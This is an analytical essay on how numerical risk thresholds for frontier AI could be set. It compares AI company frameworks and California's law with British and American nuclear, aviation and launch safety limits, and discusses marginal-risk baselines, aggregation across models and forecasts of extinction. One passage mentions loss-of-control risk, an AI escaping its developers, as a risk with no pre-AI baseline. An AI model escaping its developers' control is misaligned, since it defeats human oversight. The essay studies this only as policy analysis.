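In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) gave a more basic reason to doubt that there is an acceptable level of risk to discover. They argued that people accept options, not risks. An option combines benefits, costs and risks, and whether someone should take it depends on the alternatives.

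A patient whose disease kills half of those who leave it untreated will probably agree to an operation that has a 2% chance of killing her. If a harmless pill that works equally well then becomes available, she should refuse the operation, even though its risk has not changed. Her first choice therefore does not show that 2% is her acceptable level of risk.

This is also an argument against fixed limits in general, including those whose authors admit to making a moral judgment. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) applied the point to *de minimis* rules, which treat any risk below some level as too small to regulate. He argued that regulators should consider the technology's benefits and the views of everyone who may be exposed when they judge a risk. A one-in-a-million chance of death can still be objectionable if it brings no benefit and would cost almost nothing to remove.

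There are two ways to defend a fixed limit against Fischhoff's objection. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should always consider benefits when they define a limit, even if the people who later apply it do not. The limit then works as a standing decision about a group of similar options. This is useful in practice because a company with a new model to sell has an interest in concluding that the model's benefits justify the risk.

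HSE's equity criterion provides a different defence. If every person has a right to some level of protection, a regulator should refuse to weigh benefits against risks above that level. Two regulators with the same limit could therefore disagree about a model that exceeds it but could speed up cancer research. A regulator who set the limit by estimating typical benefits should consider raising it, since this model's benefits are unusually large, while one who set it to protect a right should not.

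### Experts who only report probabilities

Even if setting a limit is a moral judgment, perhaps experts can avoid making it. They would report how likely a harm is, and a legislature or company board would decide what to do.

Richard Rudner, an American philosopher, argued in 1953 that scientists cannot keep to this division of labour. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A scientist should want much more confidence before declaring the drug safe than before passing the buckles.

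Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses, but should say how probable they are and leave others to act on the probabilities. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance would suit them all. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted a claim about how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis, so the same problem arises for that claim. Jeffrey thought this confused having a degree of confidence with accepting a further hypothesis about it.

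The argument that setting a limit is a moral judgment holds whether Jeffrey or Rudner is right. If Jeffrey is right, the experts make no moral judgment, but whoever receives their report still has to make one. If Rudner is right, the experts also make one earlier, when they produce the estimate.

In 2000 Heather Douglas, another philosopher, made the dispute more practical by looking at what scientists do before they have a result to report. She used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on inconclusive evidence. One of her cases was a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of rat liver over the following years and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting a doubtful slide as cancer makes excessive regulation more likely, and not counting it makes it more likely that people will get too little protection.

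An AI evaluation can raise both Rudner's problem and Douglas's. Suppose a company uses a harmless substitute to test whether its model helps novices make a dangerous pathogen. Twenty novices work with the model and 20 without it. Graders decide that nine people succeeded in the first group and five in the second. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 16% of the time.

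By the 5% standard common in science, the company would report no significant effect and might release the model. By a 20% standard, it would report an effect and add safeguards. The two possible mistakes harm different people. A false alarm costs the company money and delays the model for its customers, and some patients may wait longer for treatments it would have helped develop. A missed danger harms whoever happens to be near an attack. A 5% standard guards against false alarms but does little to protect these people. Even if the model really raised the success rate from 25% to 45%, a trial this small would fail to meet the standard more often than not.

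Jeffrey's solution works well up to this point. The company's scientists can report nine successes against five, explain how uncertain the result is, and let the board decide. But suppose two of the nine successful novices left out a step that one grader considers essential and another considers obvious. If the graders fail those two, the result is seven against five, and chance would produce such a gap about 37% of the time. The graders have to decide whether to fail them before the scientists can report any result to the board.

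Testers could report both counts, and probably should. But they make many other decisions, such as how hard to try to get dangerous answers out of the model and when to stop, and could not report a separate result for every combination of decisions. A company can limit the testers' discretion by publishing a rule in advance, for instance that doubtful answers count as successes. The testers would then apply someone else's value judgment, much as HSE's assessors do when they favour safety because evidence is lacking.

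Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse, which would mean accepting more false alarms about pathogens than about minor fraud. A company has a financial reason to prefer a smaller margin, since it pays for a false alarm itself while outsiders bear much of the harm from a missed danger. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's policy and called for ways to hold developers accountable when they classify a dangerous model as safe.

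### Unreliable probabilities

Another objection is that estimates of the probabilities are too unreliable for a limit on them to mean much. There is plenty of evidence that they are unreliable. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

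Panels of forecasters disagree too. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that in 2023 nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. Another study, with 89 forecasters and other experts, put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told the newspaper that the people who carry most of the risk do not make the decisions. In her book, she says predictions have spread because "we are clueless".

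How much the disagreement between the forecasts matters depends partly on the limit. Spreading each forecast evenly over the years, and ignoring the difference between killing most people and killing everyone, gives roughly 1 in 500 per year for the higher forecast and about 1 in 20,000 for the lower one. Both would far exceed a limit of one in a million per year, so the disagreement would make no difference. Only the higher forecast would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000, so the choice of forecast would determine whether the limit was met.

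AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reissued in October 2026, would reject both comparisons. It argues that no validated method produces these numbers, so a forecast of 0.38% may be no better than one of 30%. Even if two forecasts fall on the same side of a limit, that does not make either one reliable. If this is right, and for human extinction it is at least close to right, a strict numerical limit on extinction risk should not decide which models a company may release. Koessler and colleagues similarly think that AI risk thresholds in general should only inform decisions, not determine them, until estimates improve.

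But poor estimates don't remove the need for a moral premise. AI as Normal Technology relies on the premise that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many people would agree, but someone who might die because of a model could apply a similar principle to its developer and object that the company is imposing a risk on her because of its own controversial belief that the model is safe. HSE's default for industrial hazards is the opposite of the paper's. The choice of default determines who bears the burden of ignorance. If the government waits for better evidence, the burden falls on the people exposed to the risk, and if it acts now, on the developers and the people who would have benefited.

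The objection is also weaker for smaller harms. The AI as Normal Technology essay limits its claim to forecasts of existential risk and says that quantitative forecasting in general is good. Harford describes a new project in which AI systems forecast a range of AI disasters, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. He notes that people can observe such losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. The harms in California's law and the federal bills start at a similar or smaller size. Nobody has good estimates for these either, but forecasters can check their numbers against records of past attacks and studies of what novices can do with a model.

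A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal is sceptical of forecasts of doom and calls for more attention to ordinary catastrophes. Its writers, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' claims of coming disaster, want analysts to examine the actual routes to harm and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims. They criticise a 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, although a war could kill hundreds of millions of people. The essay concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. This conclusion is sensible, but it is a judgment that hundreds of millions of deaths are bad enough to plan for, not a finding about probabilities.

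Policymakers can also handle uncertainty without asking for a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from the American think tank the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends additional tools for this. Policymakers can also set capability thresholds. Somebody would still have to decide how much capability, or how much uncertainty, is too much.

### When a judgment is hidden

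A moral judgment in a rule is hidden if a careful reader cannot tell that anyone made a choice, or cannot find a reason for the choice that she could dispute. This can happen when a drafter borrows a familiar number without noticing that there is a choice to make.

HSE does well by this standard. It states its equity, utility and technology criteria openly, and reports objections to the equity criterion, which it applies to the highest risks. Critics say this criterion often leads regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, which alarms the public and wastes money. HSE also admits that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing a child's death with an elderly person's. It describes its numbers as guidelines that people should interpret with common sense.

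HSE also gives reasons for its numbers. It defends one in a million per year as a very low risk of death by comparing it with the background risk, which is about one in 100 per year averaged over a lifetime, and by noting that people accept similar or greater risks from gas, electricity and air travel. A parent who lives near a chemical plant could argue that the average includes the deaths of the very old and is a poor comparison for her child. She can make that argument because HSE published its reasoning. HSE also says its limits reflect the "value preferences of stakeholders", but stakeholders disagree, and HSE is less open about whose preferences prevailed.

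The AI texts give fewer reasons for their limits. Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for the figures in Anthropic's first policy, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of large-scale devastation. OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm used almost the same figures. California's definition of catastrophic risk gives no reason for choosing 50 deaths rather than 20 or 500.

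Stating a probability can also conceal a judgment, which the AI Security Institute and the OECD call "quantification bias" in the 2025 post. A reader who sees "1 in 10,000 per year" may well take it for a measurement. But she also learns exactly how much risk the rule allows, and can work out how many deaths to expect if a hundred companies each stay just within the limit.

Anyone who reads "heightened risk of severe harm" in Google DeepMind's framework can see that somebody will have to make a judgment, but not how much risk that person will accept. A numerical limit specifies the level of risk but can obscure the judgment behind it. Publishing the reasons for the number would largely solve that problem. An unspecified level is harder to fix because the company may not have decided on one at all.

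## What the figure counts: harms, baselines and units

Even a limit that states a probability can be unclear about what it permits. "One in 10,000" might be the chance of 50 deaths or of a billion dollars in damage. It might be the total chance of such a loss or only the part a new model adds, and it might apply to each model, each company or each year. Changing any of these can make the limit many times looser or stricter without changing the number.

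### Deaths, dollars and injuries

Most harm thresholds in AI policy pair a number of deaths with a sum of money, and dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied price per death. California's threshold uses $1 billion and 50 deaths, which gives $20 million. xAI's 2025 framework paired the same sum with 100 deaths, which gives $10 million. The figure is also $10 million in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill under which developers would pay for catastrophic harm even if nobody could prove them negligent.

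The rate is much lower in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts. The survey gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophe, which works out at $100,000 per death.

| Text | Deaths | Damage | Dollars per death | Serious injuries treated as one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
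| OpenAI (2025) | "Thousands" | "Hundreds of billions" | Roughly $100 million | One |
| California's law and the two federal texts | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | $20 million | One |
| xAI (2025) | More than 100 | Over $1 billion | $10 million | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | 100 or more | $1 billion or more | $10 million | Five |
| Saeri and colleagues' survey | More than 1 million | Over $100 billion | $100,000 | Not stated |

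These are separate triggers, and their drafters may not have intended them as exchange rates. A school may phone a child's parents if she has a high fever or breaks her arm, without anyone thinking the two are equally bad. The way the thresholds work also suggests that nobody was trading deaths against dollars. An attack that killed 49 people, injured no one else and did $900 million in damage would miss both of California's triggers, even though at $20 million per death the total harm would be almost $1.9 billion, nearly twice the dollar threshold.

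The pairing would then need another justification, perhaps that each figure is meant to catch a different kind of disaster. A cyberattack on a stock exchange could cost billions without killing anyone, while a pathogen could kill many people without damaging property. If a legislature set each trigger at the point where it expected insurers, hospitals and ordinary courts to be overwhelmed, the ratio between the two would have no significance. It might also treat a huge financial loss as a warning that the same model could kill people next time.

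Both reasons are sensible, but the thresholds still involve weighing deaths against property damage. California attaches special duties to the risk of losing $1 billion in an incident that hurts nobody, and none to the risk of an incident that kills 40 people and does little other damage. Someone who thinks the 40 deaths are worse can fairly ask why. The fact that ordinary law already deals with 40 deaths would not explain the difference, because ordinary law deals with property damage too.

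Rates of $10 million or $20 million per death are close to the roughly $13 million that American agencies use for a statistical death avoided, but the survey's rate is far lower. This can make its main result misleading. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A financial loss alone could count as a catastrophe, so these are not estimates of the chance of a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina would have counted because it cost more than $100 billion, although it killed fewer than 2,000 people.

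Saeri and colleagues write that the examples at each level of severity may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on financial harm if they found it easier to quantify. The dollar value per casualty also varies within their scale. Their "substantial" level stops at 99 casualties or $100 million, about $1 million per casualty, which is ten times the rate for a catastrophe. They needed one scale for harms as different as fraud and the collapse of democracy, and used the best existing one they could find. It may be good enough for a rough ranking of risks, but a regulator who copied "a 10% chance of catastrophe" into a rule would also be adopting the $100 billion figure in the definition of catastrophe.

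Injuries raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. California adds deaths and serious injuries together, so a chemical attack that seriously injures 60 people and kills none exceeds its threshold. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, injuries count only when they reach 500, five times the threshold for deaths. California's approach has a good practical justification, because whether the wounded survive depends partly on how quickly they reach a hospital. A law that counted only deaths might treat the same attack as catastrophic in a remote county and as minor next to a large hospital. On the other hand, almost everyone would rather be seriously injured than killed. Medical evidence can show how well people recover from particular injuries, but not how many such injuries are as bad as a death.

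The weight could change what victims have to prove. If an attack seriously injured 450 people and met none of the bill's other triggers, the victims would still have to prove negligence or a defect, but they would not if it injured 500 people in the same way.

### Small harms that never form an incident

California's threshold applies to a "single incident". If a model helps 20 people, all strangers to one another, each make a chemical weapon, and each of them kills five people, the model has contributed to 100 deaths. That is twice California's number, but each incident is far below the threshold. A court might treat the release of the model as the single incident, though that would stretch the phrase. The Future of Life Institute's bill would count harm either per event or over any 12-month period, so the 100 deaths would qualify if they all occurred within a year.

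*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and tests them on ten incidents to look for gaps. Sudden, severe cases, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, were easy to classify, but harms that accumulate were harder. At the peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images of people an hour, and no single image would have counted as severe. The criteria covered this case only because one of them groups incidents with a shared cause.

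Ten selected incidents can show that a gap exists but not how much harm falls into it. One of the largest numbers in the paper comes from OpenAI, which reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This doesn't establish how many of them became ill because of ChatGPT.

The gap is avoidable, since EU rules already require financial firms to add together computer failures that share a root cause. For harms that occur continuously, with no incident to report, Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring them the way banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some fraud and raises the alarm when losses exceed a level it has decided to tolerate. An AI developer could do the same with psychological harm. But someone would have to decide what level is normal, and if the developer uses last year's level, it will treat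 all of last year's harm as acceptable.

### Baselines for marginal risk

A company that measures marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to a baseline, has to choose that baseline. It could be a world without modern AI, the AI that people can already use, a particular rival's model, or a model that a rival will probably release soon. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

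Suppose the yearly chance of a certain biological attack was 1% before modern AI and is 3% now. A new model would raise it to 4%, and a rival is about to release one that would do the same. With the new model, the attack would be three percentage points more likely than in a world without AI, but only one point more likely than with existing AI. Compared with the world after the rival's release, the new model may add almost nothing. If the company's limit is an increase of two points, the same model, on the same evidence, would exceed it under the first baseline and stay within it under the other two.

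Some risks have no earlier baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how often an attack would happen without language models, mostly from historical rates and past cases, and then estimates how much the models add. It notes that this works differently for loss of control. No AI could escape its developers in a world without AI, so all of the risk counts as added.

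The argument for marginal risk is that a company should judge a decision by the difference it makes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to models that anyone can download, and says that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. Withholding such a model would protect hardly anyone and would deprive people who have good uses for it. Marginal risk is also easier to measure, since a trial with novices doesn't require an estimate of how many terrorists there are. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) uses "heightened marginal risk" to help decide which dangers belong in a company's framework.

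When several developers each limit only the risk they add themselves, the total risk can be higher than any of them accepted. If five developers each accept a 1% yearly chance that their model causes a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9% per year and about 39% over ten years. Each developer can truthfully report that it added no more than 1% a year. None of them chose the 4.9% total, and someone who objects to it cannot point to a developer that exceeded its limit.

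Suppose that the other four are reckless, and each has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk from those four is already about 94%. If the fifth developer drops its safeguards and goes from 1% to 50%, the total rises by only three points. So the more dangerous its rivals are, the less its own carelessness appears to matter. Each of the five could use this argument to excuse itself, even though the total would fall from 97% to 4.9% if they all reduced their risk to 1%.

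The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that the practice of judging developers by marginal risk justifies taking unacceptable risks. Since there are only three to ten frontier developers, the post argues, one developer's share should be at least about a tenth of the total, which is still far too much if the total is intolerable. A commenter replied with an example of three developers in which the total risk is 89.28% and the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but it supports the post's wider case, because it shows that a developer's marginal contribution can look small because the risk from the others is already very high.

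Company policies have allowed for such comparisons. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks explicitly or implicitly considered their rivals' models. Anthropic's clause at the time covered rivals "on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds, so the baseline could be a model that did not yet exist. Meta would treat a model as critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, an attacker could use either, so neither model would be critical under Meta's test.

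Williams and colleagues compare such cases to a worker who works in five asbestos mines over his career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. That seems right, since otherwise the worker would have a weaker claim because he had five negligent employers instead of two.

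OpenAI's 2025 clause was more careful than most. The company would lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and only if lowering them did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It would announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions rule out some of the worst results, but the clause does not define a meaningful increase, and a company with slightly stronger safeguards than a very careless rival can still be careless.

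The factual claim behind these clauses is also often doubtful. Lowering safeguards against misuse adds little risk only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Accidents differ because they increase with use. For example, when more people use a model that gives bad medical advice, more people receive that advice. A company would also have to assess its rival's model, and in 2025 Anthropic could not yet say for certain whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stricter protection.

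*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions an older rule from European transport, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This rule also compares a system with other people's, but its baseline is good current practice, so it gets stricter as trains get safer. A clause about careless rivals has the opposite effect, because it lets the least careful company set the standard. A new train usually replaces an old one, but a new AI model often joins the models already in use. In that case, even a model exactly as safe as the last one increases the total risk.

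How fast the total can grow depends on how the rule defines a small increase. If each new model may add one percentage point, ten models can add ten points. If each may be 10% riskier than the one before, the permitted risk doubles about every seven models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth when existing models are the baseline, and says that developers of open-weight models in particular should not judge each release against their own previous one.

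A baseline without AI is fixed, so it avoids this drift. But it can also produce odd results, such as blocking a harmless update because earlier models have already used up the permitted increase. A regulator could sensibly use both measures. It could use the risk a release adds to judge whether withholding that release would help, but it would still need the total risk to judge whether people face more danger than anyone should impose on them.

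### Per hour, per launch, per model

Adding up risks also requires a unit. The American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour is a much smaller number than 1 in 10,000 per year, but the two limits are hard to compare without knowing how many aircraft are flying and for how many hours. The aviation limit also applies separately to each kind of failure that would bring an aircraft down. European guidance on the equivalent rule uses an admittedly arbitrary figure of about a hundred such failures per aircraft, so the combined probability allowed is one in ten million per flight-hour.

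If the world's airliners fly 60 million hours a year, a fleet exactly at that limit would have six such crashes a year. Someone who thought one in a billion covered all the failures together would expect one crash in about 17 years. (Real airliners do much better than the limit.)

Rules for rocket launches show how a regulator can change which harms a limit adds together. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches in the United States, used to set separate limits on the expected number of public casualties from falling debris, toxic gas and the distant effects of an explosion, such as breaking windows. Each limit was 30 in a million per launch. In 2016 the agency replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three hazards combined.

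The old limits added up to 90 in a million and the new one is 100 in a million, so the permitted total rose by only 11%. But an operator whose rocket poses almost no danger from gas or blast may now create more than three times as much risk from debris as before. That makes sense if what matters to people near the launch site is their chance of being hurt, since it makes little difference to them whether debris or gas does it. The change also removed a strange result of the old rules, which would have allowed a launch with 29 in a million from each hazard and forbidden a much safer one with 31 in a million from debris alone. (A casualty here is a death or a serious injury, so these rules also count the two alike.)

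The launch limit doesn't restrict how many rockets fly. If every launch is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, a country with 20 launches a year can expect one casualty every 500 years, and a country with 200 launches can expect one every 50. A limit per AI model would work the same way. If five companies each offered four models, and each model had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 500 per year, even though every model met a limit of 1 in 10,000.

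| The limit applies to | Permitted total per year | If each company doubles its models |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | About 1 in 500 | About 1 in 250 |
| Each company | About 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| All companies together | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

With a thousand models, the limit per model would permit a combined yearly chance of nearly 10%. Developers would also have a reason to argue about what counts as one model. A company that released the same system in three sizes, or released three updates in a year, might claim three allowances. If the limit applied to each company instead, a developer could gain another allowance by setting up a second company.

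A risk limit can apply to each model or to all models together. As long as there are 20 models, a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each permits the same total risk as a limit of 1 in 500 for all of them, so a regulator could choose whichever is easier to check. If the number of models grows, only the per-model limit lets the total risk grow with it.

A limit per flight-hour permits more deaths as flights increase, and there is a case for this, because each additional flight also benefits people who want to travel. Passengers may find the limit fair, since the risk of each trip stays the same. A person who lives under the flight path and never flies may not, because every new flight adds to her danger. People who could die in an AI-assisted attack, and who gain little from another model, are more like her than like the passengers.

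A cap on total risk would protect people better, but someone would have to divide it up. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget within a single AI system, limiting the expected harm each component may contribute over a stated period. Sharing a budget among competing companies is harder. If 20 models have already used up a yearly cap of 1 in 10,000, a regulator could reject the 21st model, even if it is the safest, or make the other companies reduce their risks to make room. Equal shares would favour companies with few users, and shares based on usage would favour the companies that entered the market first.

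## Limits on the risk to one person, and who is exposed

A company could stay within a cap on total risk while a single village bore nearly all of it. Limits on individual risk guard against this because they apply to the people most exposed. Britain's limits are the best documented, and the reasons behind them largely concern who the exposed person is and what she gets in return.

### The British figures

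The limits come from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). HSE based its limit for workers on the risks that British workers already faced. The highest risk of death that any substantial group ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 per year. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. HSE therefore drew the line between tolerable and unacceptable risk at 1 in 1,000 per year. A worker who spent 40 years at that level would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job.

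For members of the public, HSE said it "seems clear" that the limit for any single large plant should be at least ten times stricter, or 1 in 10,000. It noted that this happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. In its 2001 document, HSE describes the people this limit protects as having a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".

Michael Barnes, the lawyer who ran the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for every industry but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, since their builders could broadly achieve it. The benchmark for someone living beside a new reactor is therefore ten times stricter than the limit for someone living beside an old chemical works, because of what engineers can do rather than because either person is owed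 more protection.

At the bottom of the scale, HSE treats a risk of 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. It wrote that such a risk "does not worry us or cause us to alter our ordinary behaviour". HSE added the conditions that the activity must bring some benefit and that someone must take proper precautions, which people who borrow the number tend to leave out.

The upper limits "rarely bite", as HSE put it in 2001. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers died on the job in farming, forestry and related industries, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. HSE had based the limits on the activities that are hardest to control, and it relied on the duty to keep reducing risks to bring most industries well below them. A regulator who copied the limit of 1 in 10,000 without that duty would be copying the part of the British system that reduces risk least.

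The figures are still in use, though their interpretation may change. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says the tolerability of risk is at the heart of its decision framework. In late 2025 the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticized an "overly conservative" culture in British nuclear regulation. The government replied in March 2026 that it would convene independent experts to review how people interpret the framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). The panel was due to report by June, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

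### Why workers may face ten times the risk

HSE explained the gap between the limits for workers and the public in a passage about radiation doses. It said that workers know the risks and "have some choices in the matter", whereas the public cannot choose, and some members of the public are especially susceptible to radiation. Elsewhere it mentioned pay as a benefit for which people accept risk.

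Susceptibility is a good reason for a lower limit on doses, because the same dose is more likely to kill some people than others, but it doesn't justify a lower limit on the risk of death. A risk limit already accounts for susceptibility. If a child is twice as likely as an adult to die from a given dose, she reaches any given risk limit at half the dose. The tenfold gap in the risk limits therefore has to be justified mainly by consent and pay.

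Consent doesn't explain British practice well. A woman who reads the safety report and then buys a cheap house beside a chemical plant has arguably consented more freely than a man who works there because the town has no other employer. If consent justified the different limits for workers and residents, her limit should be at least as loose as his. But HSE advises against most new housing where a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million per year, which is a hundredth of the limit for workers. HSE's reason is that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with making an existing site safer.

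Pay has a different problem as a justification for a higher limit. It would allow a plant to send every nearby household a yearly cheque and then expose them all to a risk of 1 in 1,000. Some adults would be glad of the money, but their children would have no say. Poor people would also accept smaller cheques, so the most dangerous plants would tend to end up near them.

The American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette has criticized the gap between workers' protection and the public's. Defenders of the gap often rely on the compensating wage differential, economists' term for the extra pay that dangerous jobs are supposed to carry. She argues that extra pay justifies extra risk only if workers understand the danger and could realistically take other jobs, and that many people in the most dangerous work meet neither condition. If she is right, many workers deserve protection closer to the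 public's.

Even if consent and pay justify some gap between the limits for workers and the public, they don't justify a tenfold gap in particular, and HSE gives no calculation for that factor. Choosing ten over nine is a matter of convention. The choice between ten and three is more than that, because a factor of three would let a plant expose its neighbours to a risk of about 1 in 3,000.

Separate limits also work only if the two groups can be exposed separately. Refinery workers face more risk than their neighbours because they work next to the pipes. An engineer at an AI company is well paid and knows more than most people about what the company's models can do, but a pandemic that a model helped to start would reach her neighbours as easily as her. A looser limit for people who consented would be useless for such a danger, since the developer cannot expose them without exposing everyone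 else.

### A limit tied to the background

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead set a goal in 1986 that the risk of fatal cancer to people near a nuclear plant from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. A companion goal applies the same percentage to deaths soon after a reactor accident, relative to deaths from other accidents. Neither goal covers workers. The goals come from a policy statement, not a regulation, but they have shaped the NRC's guidelines.

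HSE put the average risk of fatal cancer in Britain at about 1 in 300 per year. Under the American cancer goal, a British plant could add about 1 in 300,000 per year to that risk, which lies between HSE's benchmark for new reactors and its broadly acceptable level. The two countries therefore reached fairly similar numbers using different methods.

A limit set as a fraction of the background risk is easy to understand. A person who already has a 1 in 300 chance of dying of cancer each year has little reason to change her life over an extra thousandth of that. But the background risk is mostly misfortune, and nobody gave permission for it. The extra risk is small by comparison, which means people would have trouble noticing it. Among 300,000 neighbours, about a thousand would die of cancer each year anyway, and no study could pick out the one additional death. It would be odd to let a company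 cause a death every year because nobody could identify the victim.

A limit of this kind also loosens as fatal accidents become more common. In a country with ten times as many fatal accidents, the same percentage would permit ten times as many deaths, so the people already worst off would get the least protection. If a government recalculated the limit regularly, an epidemic of drug overdoses, most of which count as accidents, would raise the permitted risk of death for people living near reactors.

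Background risk also depends on age. In HSE's figures, a British man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year, and a man of 60 about 1 in 65. A limit of 0.1% of each man's own background risk would be about 17 times lower for the younger man. Some people would welcome that, since he has more years to lose. The NRC uses population averages, so its limit doesn't vary with age, but this is also a choice about how to treat the young.

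### Eight billion neighbours

The same individual risk means very different numbers of deaths in a village and in the world.

| Yearly risk to each person | HSE's use of the figure | Expected deaths in a village of 1,000 | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit for workers | 1 a year | 8 million a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | Limit for the public | 1 in 10 years | 800,000 a year |
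| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | 1 in 100 years | 80,000 a year |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000 years | 8,000 a year |

An AI developer that exposed everyone in the world to HSE's risk limit for the British public could expect to kill 800,000 people a year, about two-thirds as many as die on the world's roads. At the lower level of risk that HSE regards as broadly acceptable, the developer could still expect to kill 8,000 people a year. HSE would almost certainly not accept a factory that killed that many, however evenly it spread the risk. In 2001 HSE wrote that a low average risk to each person could still be unacceptable because of "the totality of such risks across the affected population".

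The British limit can leave out the size of the population because few people live near any one plant and the danger falls quickly with distance. HSE estimated that most people near a modern nuclear station would face a risk of roughly 1 in a million per year, with a handful slightly above 1 in 100,000, and that people elsewhere in the country would face far less. The danger from a pathogen or malicious software does not fall with distance in this way.

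The limit also applies to each plant separately. That works when hardly anyone lives beside two plants, but everyone could be exposed to every frontier model at once. Twenty models, each at the public limit, would together expose each person to a risk twice the British limit for workers. Someone who found the risk from a plant intolerable could at least try to move away, which would not be possible with the models.

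Each person's yearly risk of death is 1 in a million whether 8,000 people die every year or there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies at once. Limits on accidents with many deaths exist partly because individual risk doesn't reflect this difference.

Somebody who decides for the whole world has to consider the 8,000 deaths as well as the risk to each person. A defender of the one-in-a-million figure could reply that 8,000 deaths sounds alarming only because the world is large. Around 60 million people die every year, so nobody's own prospects would noticeably change, and a risk that a villager can reasonably ignore does not become unreasonable to ignore because eight billion strangers share it. This is a serious argument, but it shows only that each person has little to fear for herself.

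### The same deaths, shared differently

Two projects might each be expected to kill eight people a year. One spreads the risk over the whole world, so that each person has a 1 in a billion chance of being killed each year. The other concentrates it on 800 villagers, who each have a 1 in 100 chance. An individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year permits the first project and forbids the second. Most people would probably agree with that result, since the second project would be expected to kill about a third of the villagers within 40 years.

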